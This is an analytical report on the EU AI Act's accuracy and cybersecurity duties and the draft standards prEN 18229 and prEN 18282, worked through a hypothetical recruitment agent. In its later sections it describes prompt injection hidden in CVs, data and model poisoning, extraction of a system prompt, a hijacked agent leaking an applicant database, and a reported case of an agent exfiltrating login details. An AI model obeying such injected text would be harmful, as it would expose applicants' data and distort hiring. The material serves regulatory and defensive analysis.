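In February 2026, prEN 18229-2 was still titled "Accuracy and robustness". The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), produced for JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, said the draft provided terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for both subjects. The working group had finished reviewing comments and was about to send its final version to the Commission, before the enquiry.

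By July, the title of prEN 18229-2 had changed to "Transparency", according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. DIN, the German standards body, lists accuracy as Part 4 and, on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, robustness as a new Part 5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, updated in October, still connected prEN 18229-2 with robustness, and DIN still shows the old title above a summary that mentions only transparency.

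The framework now has five parts. The date for Part 1 comes from *prEN 18229-1*, a page on iTeh Standards' online shop, and the dates for the other parts come from DIN.

| Part | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German edition of the draft dated September 2026 |
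| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

DIN gives no reason for the split. The five parts match five of the ten areas in the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards, so the aim may have been to give each area its own document. The split would also allow the Commission to cite the accuracy standard even if the robustness standard failed its review.

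The working group had a nearly finished text in February, so the August date probably marks the formal start of the separate projects, not the start of writing. But DIN's entries for accuracy and robustness show no draft open for comment yet. The robustness draft could also be poorly received at enquiry. ETUC reports that the quality management draft failed to win enough votes at its enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. CEN-CENELEC still published that standard about six months after the enquiry closed. If the robustness draft met the same response, it could not skip the Formal Vote.

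Little about the standard's content is public. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market. It adds that the document is not specific to any sector. This description does not show whether the standard will set minimum accuracy levels, prescribe metrics or only explain how to choose them.

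Nannini and colleagues worked with the January 2026 drafts, including prEN 18229-2 when it still covered accuracy and robustness. They say the drafts are "understood to address agentic architectures within their respective scopes". Confidentiality rules kept them from describing the clauses, so readers have to take this on trust. They also say that their statements about what the unpublished standards will require are deductions from the Act.

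Several narrower standards should help with measurement. Nannini and colleagues list three that bear on accuracy:

- prEN ISO/IEC 23282 covers systems that process language. According to ETUC, it explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluation methods, and sets requirements for using the metrics it describes.
- prEN 18281 covers evaluation methods for computer vision systems.
- ISO/IEC 4213 covers classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. Its second edition is in preparation.

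Portail Qualité still listed all three as under development in July. For robustness, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, and ETUC gave 27 April 2026 as the end of the standard's final ballot. The provider of the recruitment agent might use the language standard to test how well the agent reads CVs, the vision standard for scanned pages and ISO/IEC 4213 for the ranking. Judging by their titles and published scopes, none of these documents is about measuring a chain of steps in which a system reads, decides and acts.

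### How specific a general standard can be

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the Act and the planned standards leave robustness so underspecified that providers will have to make arbitrary choices. A robust system is, roughly, one that keeps performing when its inputs change a little. Testing this requires deciding which aspect of performance must hold steady ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For the recruitment agent, the provider might decide that recall must hold steady when CVs arrive as scans, in another language or with unfamiliar job titles.

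They illustrate this with two studies of convolutional neural networks that classify medical images. In one, researchers tested a model that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and measured both the loss of performance and the share of attacks that succeeded. In the other, researchers trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it worked on a different population.

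The comparison shows how much robustness tests can differ for similar systems, but it doesn't show that each system needed only the test it got. Someone could also attack the tuberculosis model, and the kidney model also has to work in new hospitals. The attacks on the kidney model would mostly count as cybersecurity tests under the Act. Tamponi and colleagues use "robustness" broadly, as researchers do, so some of the detail they find missing belongs in the cybersecurity standard.

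As a remedy, they propose general standards that would set common terms and principles. Standards for particular fields would list the disturbances a system is likely to encounter and link them to stages of its development. The standards bodies would also run a repository of tests, metrics and benchmarks, to which providers could add new methods and their own experience. It would include regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by national authorities.

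A repository could keep up with new techniques much better than a standard that takes years to revise. But Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be "only informative". If the recruitment agent's provider used a newer and better test from the repository, it would have stronger evidence but no additional presumption of conformity.

Bisconti and Galisai defend leaving thresholds out of general standards. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, so any single figure would be too strict for some systems or too lax for others. In their view, a general standard should specify the methods and the evidence, and leave "hooks" where sector-specific standards can add targets. StandICT.eu lists Bisconti among the experts involved in the trustworthiness framework, so some of the drafters may see their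 task similarly.

They are right about a single threshold, and Tamponi and colleagues do not ask for one. Both papers call for general standards with more specific ones on top. The ten areas in M/613 include no separate standard for recruitment, so until someone writes one, the recruitment agent's provider will probably have to set its own threshold and justify it through its risk management. This fits poorly with the Commission's criterion that a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

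Tamponi and colleagues point out that, under the Commission's original request, a standard that could not cover every purpose was at least to offer a range of technical options with guidance on applying them. A general standard could also prescribe how to derive a threshold. For example, it could require the provider to have experienced recruiters sort the same applications as the agent and compare their error rate with the agent's. This would give an authority something to check without imposing the same threshold on hiring software and medical devices.

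### Which accuracy figure an agent's provider should declare

Agents raise a further question about Article 15(3), because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose the recruitment agent handles a post with six applicants. It reads six CVs, makes six database queries, ranks the candidates once, sends six emails and reports to the recruiter, which makes 20 steps. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

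0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

So about one task in three contains at least one failure, even though the agent is 98% accurate at each step. At 99% accuracy per step, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. To succeed at 98% of whole tasks, the agent would need about 99.9% accuracy per step.

Real failures are rarely independent. If the agent fails mainly on a few unusual posts, its mistakes cluster in those tasks and more of the others are flawless. If each step succeeds 98% of the time within real tasks, the share of flawless tasks can be between 60% and 98%, depending on how the failures overlap. It could be lower still if the provider measured each step separately with clean inputs, because in a real task a misread CV also spoils the ranking. But an agent may also notice a failed query and repeat it, so that the task still succeeds. The provider therefore cannot reliably calculate the success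 rate for whole tasks from the steps and has to test complete tasks.

This also limits one piece of advice from Nolte and colleagues, who argue that Article 15 requires the provider to assess each component and then combine the results into an assessment of the whole system. Component tests help find the source of a failure, but for an agent they cannot replace a test of the whole system.

The provider should put the whole-task figure first. Article 3(18) defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the recruitment agent's purpose is to shortlist and invite the right people. An employer who reads "98%" in the instructions would naturally take it to mean how well the agent does that. The per-step figure can appear next to the whole-task figure, clearly labelled.

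A whole-task figure means little unless the provider also states the length of the task and what counts as success. With 60 applicants instead of six, the same agent would take 182 steps, and at 98% per step it would complete fewer than 3% of tasks without any failure. Many of those failures would be harmless, such as a clumsy sentence in an email. The figure would be more useful if the provider defined success as shortlisting the right people and sending each applicant the right message, and reported results separately for posts with few applicants and posts with many.

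AESIA's guide uses "reachability" to mean the multi-step accuracy of a system that works as an agent, that is, whether it reaches defined goals or enters failure states that it should avoid. The provider could apply this by declaring how often the agent completes the task and how often it does something seriously wrong, such as rejecting a person whom the recruiter had selected. With a single accuracy figure, an agent that stops and asks for help in a third of its tasks, which is a nuisance, could score the same as one that sends wrong rejections in a third of them, which makes it unusable.

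The provider should also show how precise the figure is. If 134 of 200 test tasks succeed, the result is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 73%. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require such intervals for safety-relevant metrics, and a statement of which functions and interactions the provider has not tested. For the recruitment agent, the provider might state that it tested the agent only on CVs in English and with one brand of applicant database.

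Article 15(3) does not clearly require any of this. Its reference to "relevant" metrics gives an authority grounds to object if a provider advertises only the per-step figure, but the provider could reply that the Act leaves the choice of metric to providers. The accuracy standard could resolve this by requiring a whole-task figure for any system that works in several steps.

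## Resistance to attack: Article 15(5) and draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. How strong the protection must be depends on the circumstances and risks, and the paragraph lists types of attack that the provider must consider. Some papers cite this duty as Article 15(4), its number in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

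JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, repeats that list in its scope. Anyone can buy the draft, but the free sample on iTeh Standards' shop page, *Artificial intelligence*, stops partway through the definitions. It includes the contents list, the introduction, the scope and almost 50 defined terms. It shows only the headings for the requirements in clauses 5 to 12.

### Who counts as an attacker

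Article 15(5), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV fits this description, because her permission to upload the file does not extend to giving the employer's software instructions. A recruiter who tells the agent to rank a friend first is a harder case, because he works for the deployer and has a right to use the system. Article 15(5) probably does not cover him, and the employer would have to deal with him through its own rules.

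The draft refers to "unauthorized" third parties in its introduction, as Article 15(5) does, but to "malicious" ones in its definition of cybersecurity, a word that comes from Recital 76. A student who hides a harmless instruction to see whether the agent follows it is unauthorised but hardly malicious. The provider should still plan for her, because the article is binding and the recital is not, and because the software cannot detect her motive.

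An attack alters the agent's use if it makes the agent email the applicant database to a stranger, a task the agent was not bought to do. It alters the outputs if it puts a weak candidate at the top of the shortlist. It alters performance if someone uploads so many junk CVs that the agent cannot finish a shortlist in time.

Theft fits the wording of Article 15(5) less well, because someone who copies the model or extracts personal data from it may not alter its use, outputs or performance. But the same paragraph later lists confidentiality attacks, and Nolte and colleagues read it as protecting confidentiality as well as integrity and availability, including against theft of a model's parameters. The draft standard removes most of the doubt, because its definition of cybersecurity also covers attempts to "compromise its security properties".

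### Which weaknesses count and how much protection is enough

Article 15(5) refers first to "system vulnerabilities" and later to "AI specific vulnerabilities", but the Act defines neither term. Nolte and colleagues treat the second group as a subset of the first. They propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a program that follows rules written by people.

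Suppose a simple keyword counter ranked the applicants instead of a language model. A hidden sentence telling it to rank a CV first would have no effect, so that vulnerability is AI-specific. A weak password on the applicant database would be just as dangerous, so that vulnerability is conventional. The email tool is harder to classify, because a keyword counter would never use it to send anyone the database, but the tool could still write to any address.

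prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for the draft, states that the document does not address conventional cybersecurity. This matches slides by the AI Office (2025), in which the Cyber Resilience Act sets general security rules for all digital products and the AI Act adds rules specific to AI. But the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers all kinds of system vulnerabilities. A provider that fully followed prEN 18282 would therefore still need other evidence about passwords, servers and network connections, and Annex ZA would have to make clear that the standard does not cover these.

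The next sentence of Article 15(5) requires the technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues take the circumstances to be any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect security, and the risks to be those to health, safety and fundamental rights. They argue that the law cannot demand complete protection because nobody can foresee every type of attack and attackers adapt to each defence. So the provider has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the Act's other requirements. A filter that rejected every CV containing the word "instructions" would stop some attacks on the recruitment agent but also reject honest technical writers.

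Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, whereas Article 15(4) also requires organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's data protection regulation and its NIS 2 cybersecurity directive both require organisational measures for security, and they find it unclear whether the AI Act implies the same. The draft standard's scope covers "organizational and technical solutions", but its organisational controls are listed in Annex B, which is "informative", meaning that a provider can follow the standard without taking the annex's advice.

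### The attacks on the list

The last sentence of Article 15(5) requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several types of attack. The examples in the table assume that the provider fine-tunes (further trains) its model on applications from past customers.

| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Example with the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
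| Data poisoning | Manipulates the data that trains the model | Submits hundreds of fake applications that later become training data |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with the model or a ready-made part of it | Publishes a free CV-reading model that scores any CV with a secret phrase highly, and the provider builds it in |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Feeds a finished model an input that makes it go wrong | Rewords a weak CV until it ranks near the top |
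| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts information about the training data, the model or its instructions | Gets the agent to include its secret ranking criteria in a rejection email |
| Model flaws | Exploits a weakness in the model's design or configuration | Notices that the model gives too much weight to the last lines of a CV, and fills them with skills |

The words "where appropriate" allow a provider to leave out measures that make no sense for its system. If the provider of the recruitment agent never trained on customers' data, it would have much less to do about data poisoning. But Nolte and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive, and that other parts of a system may also have AI-specific vulnerabilities.

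They also criticise "model flaws" as a vague term with no established meaning in machine learning, and ask the standards bodies to define it. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the attacks listed before "model flaws" work against models that function exactly as designed. The draft defines the term fairly broadly, as a weakness in a model's "design, architecture, configuration, or implementation" that someone exploits, and a note lists insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour as a possible source. Configuration includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider gives the model, so a carelessly written system prompt could count as a model flaw even if the code has no bugs.

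Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits its description of inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It fits prEN 18282's definition of an adversarial example less well. That definition requires a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", such as noise added to a picture, and a paragraph of instructions hidden in a CV is not a small change. The draft's definition of model evasion is wide enough to include prompt injection, since it covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

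The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. In the indirect form, an attacker "embeds instructions within data that are later processed as input". A note lists documents, web content and retrieved information as possible sources, so an attack through a CV clearly counts as indirect prompt injection.

The definitions overlap, however. The Act limits data poisoning to training data, but the draft extends it to data that a system retrieves or uses "during inference" (while it is running). Suppose the recruitment agent saves a CV in the applicant database and reads it again months later for another post. A hidden instruction in that CV could be data poisoning, model evasion and indirect prompt injection at once. The overlap matters because the draft covers data poisoning, model evasion and generative AI in separate clauses, rather than requiring the same measures for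 all three attacks. The provider would do best to describe the attack in one place in its file and refer to it from the other relevant places.

### Where the draft stands

Work on prEN 18282 began on 2 October 2024, according to DIN's project page. Working Group 5 of JTC 21 is drafting it, and Danish Standards runs the group's secretariat. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists Patrick Bezombes and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug as convenors and Marzia Bolpagni as chair, but doesn't name their employers.

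CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date iTeh Standards lists for that step. In Germany, people could comment until 15 July, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the draft for sale from €149.80. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the Serbian standards body, gives 6 July as the close of the enquiry stage. SFS Finnish Standards' *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026) announced an online event on 22 June, which Danish Standards organised with other Nordic bodies and CEN-CENELEC to present the draft and explain how to comment.

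Neither the result of the enquiry nor a later text appears to be public. If the vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC can skip the Formal Vote, and the published standard could be very close to the May draft. The text could change considerably if the vote was negative, as it was for the quality management draft.

iTeh Standards gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. This is plausible, because the quality management standard also took about eight months from enquiry to adoption. If the Commission then needed another three months to cite prEN 18282, providers would have the presumption of conformity by about April 2027, over seven months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. But the date is only a forecast, and the project has already missed one deadline by a wide margin.

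### From circumstances to threats

The main clauses follow the order in which a provider would build its case. Clause 5 sets an overall framework, including "required outcomes". The provider then determines the relevant circumstances (clause 6), identifies vulnerabilities and threats (clauses 7 and 8), judges the risks (clause 9), selects measures (clause 10), tests the system (clause 11) and documents everything (clause 12). These clauses run from page 17 to page 42 of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the sample copy of the draft.

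The sample shows only the headings of these clauses, so a worked example has to rely on those and the definitions. For clause 6, the provider of the recruitment agent would probably record what the agent is for, what an attacker might want and how employers use it. The agent shortlists applicants and emails them without human approval, and anyone with the link to a job advertisement can upload a CV. The assets to protect include the applicant database, the employer's email account, the model and its system prompt. The provider would compare this list with Annex D, which covers "AI-specific assets" and is normative, so it forms part of the requirements.

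The draft unusually defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk, and uses "environment" for structural, long-term factors. The fact that the recruitment agent reads documents from strangers is part of its environment. A week in which one advertisement attracts 2,000 CVs and the recruiters stop checking the results is a circumstance. A provider should record both. A strict reading of the definition might suggest that only short-term conditions matter, but Nolte and colleagues read "circumstances" in the Act much more widely. The drafters probably did not intend to leave out long-term factors either, since Clause 6 has separate parts on operational context and on assets.

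A vulnerability is a weakness, and a threat is something that could take advantage of it. For clause 7, the provider might record these vulnerabilities:

- The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions in a CV from the recruiter's instructions.
- The software that extracts text from CVs also picks up text that a person cannot see.
- The email tool accepts any address and any message.
- The provider fine-tunes the model on applications that it has not checked.

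The problem with the email tool may be what the draft calls an operational vulnerability, a weakness in a system's environment, configuration or use. Because the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, it is unclear how far clause 7 covers what an agent's tools can do.

For clause 8, the provider would consider who might exploit these weaknesses. Applicants want to rank higher, and they need no technical skill to try, since anyone can paste white text into a document. A data thief might apply for a job only to reach the database. A company that sells coaching to applicants might send in dozens of CVs under different names to learn the ranking criteria. Someone might also submit fake applications in bulk to influence the next version of the model.

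Clauses 7 and 8 each end with a part that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another. If the provider numbers its entries and refers to them by number throughout, an authority can look up who might exploit any vulnerability and what the provider has done about it. The authority could also easily spot a vulnerability that has no measure against it.

### Judging the risks

A calculation shows why clause 9 comes before the choice of measures. Suppose the provider's customers receive 100,000 CVs a year, and one in 200 of them (500 CVs) contains a hidden instruction to rank it first. If the agent obeys 2% of these instructions, ten shortlists a year are wrong, and each probably deprives one person of an interview.

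If five people a year try to steal an applicant database with the same technique, a 2% success rate means one theft about every ten years. If the database holds the records of 40,000 people, that averages 4,000 victims a year, compared with ten for the manipulated rankings. The provider should deal with the theft first, although it is much rarer. The calculation assumes that each thief tries only once, but a patient one would keep rewording the CV until something worked.

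The comparison has limits because losing an interview and having a CV leaked are different kinds of harm. The draft's two definitions of risk don't make the comparison easier. One, from the AI Act, combines the probability and severity of harm. The other, for "cybersecurity risk", comes from the Cyber Resilience Act and covers loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that refers to harm "to an organization".

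The AI Act, however, is mainly concerned with harm to people. When a hidden instruction removes a qualified applicant from the shortlist, the employer may never notice and may lose very little. A provider that considered only harm to organisations could record this as a minor risk, even though the applicant may miss out on a job. The provider should therefore judge each attack by its effect on applicants as well as on the employer.

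The other standards may correct for this. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 does not set up a separate risk management process, and its results can feed into the overall process for the AI system. prEN 18228 covers that overall process. According to ETUC, it includes risks to fundamental rights and methods for deciding whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. Clause 9.3 of prEN 18282 covers accepting risks and connecting them to those wider measures. Under that clause, the recruitment agent's provider might record that it accepts a small number of manipulated rankings if a recruiter checks each shortlist, but not any realistic chance of losing the database.

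### The five kinds of measure

Clause 10 applies each of the five verbs in Article 15(5) to each of the five types of attack, which gives 25 short sub-clauses, from preventing data poisoning to controlling model flaws. The Commission's request requires the standard to cover every element of Article 15(5), and this layout lets a reviewer check the headings against the Act one by one.

The sample includes the definitions of "detect" and "control" but ends before those of "prevent", "respond" and "resolve". The draft defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, for example by monitoring the system's behaviour or looking for unusual data. This can happen during training, deployment or operation. In ordinary security work, preventing an attack means stopping it from succeeding, responding means acting during or just after it, and resolving it means removing the cause and repairing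 the damage.

"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. It covers measures to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of attacks over time, on the assumption that some will succeed, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk.

The provider of the recruitment agent might record the following measures against two of the attacks:

| Kind of measure | Hidden instructions in a CV | Fake applications in the training data |
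|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Turn each CV into an image and read the text back, so that invisible text disappears | Train only on applications from people whom an employer has interviewed |
| Detect | Flag CVs that contain text addressed to an AI system | Search for groups of nearly identical applications before training |
| Respond | Pause the task and show the CV to the recruiter | Stop the training and set the suspicious applications aside |
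| Resolve | Repair the text reader, rank the applicants again and correct any wrong emails | Train the model again without the fake applications |
| Control | Let the agent send only fixed email templates to addresses on the applicant list | Give the new model to a few customers first and keep the old one ready |

The control on the email tool applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a system only the access rights its task needs. With fixed templates, the agent can no longer write free text or attach files, so it could not email the database to the attacker or reveal its ranking criteria in a rejection email. Restricting the tool to addresses on the applicant list would not be enough, because the attacker is an applicant and could have the database sent to her own address.

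The same control does not prevent manipulated rankings, because the provider cannot remove the agent's ability to rank people, which is its job. Turning the CV into an image does not help either if the attacker writes the instruction in normal black text, perhaps in a list of hobbies that nobody reads. For the ranking attack, the provider has to rely more on detection and on the recruiter. The draft's contents list does not show whether it sets a minimum performance level for detection tools.

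The measures can also conflict with other requirements. Reading text back from an image introduces errors, so the agent might misread an unusual name or job title and rank an honest applicant lower. The provider would need to repeat its accuracy tests with the measure in place.

### Generative AI and alternative measures

Generative AI has its own clause, 10.6, headed "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs [large language models])". According to the page numbers in the sample copy, it begins on page 35 and clause 11 begins on page 36, so it can hardly be longer than a page and a half, compared with about 11 pages for the clauses on the other types of attack. Clause 10.6 also has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure.

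Clause 10.6 is short, but it may still have a large effect if it refers back to the longer clauses. Clause 10.3 on adversarial attacks could also apply to language models, in which case 10.6 might only need to add a few points. Still, 10.6 gives little space to the technology that the recruitment agent and most similar products run on.

The provider of the recruitment agent may also be unable to apply some measures in the other clauses. A common defence against adversarial examples is to train the model on hostile inputs until it learns to handle them, but this provider uses another company's model over the internet and may have only limited means of training it. Principle 3 in the draft's introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation.

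In this case, the provider might record that it has no access to the model's parameters, that it filters the CVs and limits the email tool instead, and how often attacks still succeed in its tests. It should also record what it asked the model's developer for, because Article 25(4) entitles it to some technical help, and it could hardly claim that a technique was unattainable if it had never asked.

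Principle 3 is useful because defences change quickly, and without it a provider could lose the presumption of conformity by replacing an outdated technique with a better one. But the principle includes no test for what is reasonably attainable, so a provider could easily use cost as an excuse. Recruitment systems need no outside assessment before sale, so their providers would also decide whether their own justifications were adequate.

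It is also unclear whether a provider that relies on principle 3 keeps the full presumption. Introductions to standards do not normally contain requirements, and an authority could argue that a provider that departs from clause 10 has not applied that clause. The provider could reply that, according to the introduction, readers should apply the whole document in line with the principles. The Commission may raise this in its review because it thinks standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices. CEN and CENELEC could settle the question by moving the principle into clause 10 and listing what a justification must contain.

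The other principles are less controversial. Under principle 1, the standard applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems, such as an email assistant, can follow it voluntarily. Under principle 2, the standard does not replace requirements on matters such as data governance and human oversight. Principle 4 is that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack, which agrees with how Nolte and colleagues read the Act.

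### Testing and the finished file

Clause 11 has separate parts for testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and the exploitation of models or algorithms. It also covers red-team testing, in which people attack the system as a real opponent would, and "composite" testing, which presumably means combining several attacks. An attacker could realistically combine attacks on the recruitment agent by first getting it to reveal its system prompt and then using that knowledge to write a more convincing hidden instruction. Testing each attack separately might miss this combination.

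Part of clause 11 covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. An ordinary applicant knows only that software reads the CVs, while a former employee of the provider may know the system prompt and the wording of the filters. The provider would have to decide which of these people its tests represent and write down why. Testing only against the ordinary applicant would be cheaper and give better results, but would show little about how well the agent resists an attacker with inside knowledge.

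Clause 11.2 covers "life cycle triggers", which are probably events that require new tests. For the recruitment agent, the most important trigger would be a new version of the underlying model. The provider might also repeat the tests when it adds a tool, changes the system prompt or learns of a new type of attack. If the model's developer can update the model without notice, the provider needs a contract term that requires a warning. The clause ends with less than a page of acceptance criteria, which define when a result is good enough.

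Clause 12 then requires the provider to document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests. If the provider has kept records at each step, most of this work is putting them in order. The file should also show failures. Suppose the tests include 300 CVs with instructions in ordinary black text, and the agent obeys the instructions in nine. Recording only the tests with invisible text would make the file look better, but the authority could easily test the agent with a black-text CV of its own. An honest entry would give the result, name the recruiter's check as the remaining safeguard and explain why the provider considers the risk acceptable.

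The last part of clause 12 covers the instructions for use, which make security partly the employer's task. Article 13 requires these instructions to state the level of cybersecurity the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Under Article 26(1), the employer, as deployer, must take technical and organisational measures to use the system as instructed. Nolte and colleagues think this reduces the uncertainty about organisational measures in Article 15(5), because the deployer has to take them even if the provider's duty is unclear.

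For the recruitment agent, the instructions might tell the employer to connect an email account used only for recruitment, have a person look at every flagged CV, and check each shortlist before inviting anyone. The provider has to be careful how much detail it gives, since applicants could get hold of the instructions. It can warn employers that the agent sometimes obeys text in a CV, but leave out the wording that made it do so.

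## Whether the drafts fit agents that use tools

Critics doubt that the Act and its draft standards suit agents that use tools. They object that Article 15 lists attacks on models, that an agent can cause harm using permissions it legitimately holds, that agents keep changing after they are sold, and that no single company controls the whole defence.

### From a hidden instruction to a data leak

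Suppose a data thief applies for the accounting post and puts text in the CV that a person would not see. A recruiter then asks the agent for a shortlist. The table lists each step of the attack through the agent, with the relevant provisions of the Act and clauses of prEN 18282.

| Step | What happens | AI Act | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The thief uploads the CV through the ordinary application form | Article 15(5): attempts by "unauthorised third parties" | Clause 8 on threats |
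| Reading | The software extracts all the text, including the hidden part, and adds it to the model's input | Article 15(5): inputs meant to make the model err | Clause 7 on vulnerabilities, clauses 10.3 and 10.6 |
| Request | The model treats the hidden text as part of its task and asks for records that the shortlist does not need | Article 15(5): altering the system's use | Clauses 10.3 and 10.6 |
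| Action | The surrounding software runs the query and emails the result, because the agent's account has permission for both | Article 15(5): exploiting "system vulnerabilities" | Unclear, because conventional access control is outside the scope |
| Discovery | The employer finds the email in the log, or hears of the leak from someone else | Article 12 on logs, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on the deployer's monitoring | The parts of clause 10 on detecting, responding and resolving |

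No step breaks an access rule. The agent needs the database to check whether people have applied before, and it needs to email applicants, one of whom is the thief. Security engineers call this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case with a different product, Google's Antigravity agent. Hidden instructions on a website prompted the agent to collect a user's login details and code and send them out.

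The worst outcome of the attack is the loss of the database, which the draft's definition of a confidentiality attack does not clearly cover. In the sample on iTeh Standards' page, the definition gives three examples of what an attacker might extract: information about the training data, the model's parameters, or the system's own behaviour, such as its system prompt. An applicant database that the agent only consults is none of these. The examples are not exhaustive, since the definition introduces them with "for instance", and the list of AI-specific assets in Annex D may include connected databases. If it does not, a provider could test thoroughly for leaks of the system prompt without checking whether the agent can be made to email the database to a stranger.

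### Attacks on models and attacks on agents

Gardhouse and colleagues call the list of attacks in Article 15(5) "not well-suited to AI agents". The list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. They are more worried about an attacker who makes an agent carry out a plan over a long period, or combine actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a hijacked recruitment agent might add one other applicant's phone number to an otherwise normal email every few days. Someone checking the emails one at a time could easily miss the pattern.

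*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), a newspaper-style summary of the paper by two of its three authors, goes further. It contrasts the listed attacks with prompt injection, as if the list left it out. That is too strong, because prompt injection fits the list's description of inputs designed to make a model err. The article also appeared on 5 May 2026, two days before CEN and CENELEC sent prEN 18282 to enquiry. That draft defines indirect prompt injection.

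The list of attacks in Article 15(5) is not exhaustive, and the provision's first sentence covers any attempt by outsiders to alter a system's use by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the article is broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation. According to Nannini and colleagues, the legislature chose to regulate AI systems rather than particular designs so that it would not have to revise the definitions whenever the technology changed. An authority could therefore object to an agent that leaks data slowly over many tasks, even though the Act does not name this attack.

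The Act's risk management provisions also help, because Article 9 requires the provider to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include the results of interaction with other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 9(3) confines the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. This limit matters for harms that nobody could foresee, but the provider of the recruitment agent can foresee hostile CVs and redesign the email tool.

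The objection applies more strongly to the draft standard than to the Act, because clause 10 of the draft treats the listed attacks one by one. The slow leak has no obvious place there. It begins as a prompt injection and continues through ordinary tool calls, and the harm comes from the total amount leaked. A provider could work conscientiously through every heading of clause 10 without considering it. The composite and red-team testing in clause 11 might catch it, but only if the testers let the agent run through many tasks and look at the emails together.

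### Limits outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that developers should put restrictions on an agent in the interface between the agent and its tools. They do not count a system prompt instruction, such as "never email the applicant database", as a security control, because the model may fail to follow it, particularly after a prompt injection. Their example is an agent that summarises a user's email. It needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so the developer should connect it only to the reading function. A hostile message could still spoil the summary, but it could not make the agent send an email, because the agent would have no tool for it.

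They infer three aims from Article 15. An agent should not be able to do more than the person it works for. The developer should enforce access rules at a point the model cannot bypass. The developer should also restrict open-ended abilities, such as running any code the model writes.

The summarising agent is an easy case, though. The recruitment agent has to send emails and look people up, so its provider cannot simply remove those tools and has to narrow them. Several of the measures that Nannini and colleagues recommend would translate like this:

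- The software opens only the records of people who applied for the post in question, and only if the recruiter could open them too.
- It gives the agent a login for a tool just before a particular action and withdraws it afterwards.
- Once the agent has read a CV, the software blocks riskier actions, such as free-text email, for the rest of the task.
- The log shows whether the recruiter or the agent started each action.

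Suppose 60 of the 40,000 people in the database applied for the accounting post. If the agent can open the whole database, one successful injection could expose all 40,000. If it can open only the records of applicants for that post, the injection could expose only 60. To get more, the thief would have to apply for another post and succeed again. Limiting access doesn't make the model better at resisting hidden instructions, but it greatly reduces the damage if an injection succeeds.

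Some harm remains possible even with narrow permissions. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey by Kim and others, which found that current defences do not stop an agent from doing harm within its permissions, or stop a compromise in one tool from spreading to others. The recruitment agent must be able to reject people, so an injected instruction could make it send the best candidate a rejection, using the correct template and address.

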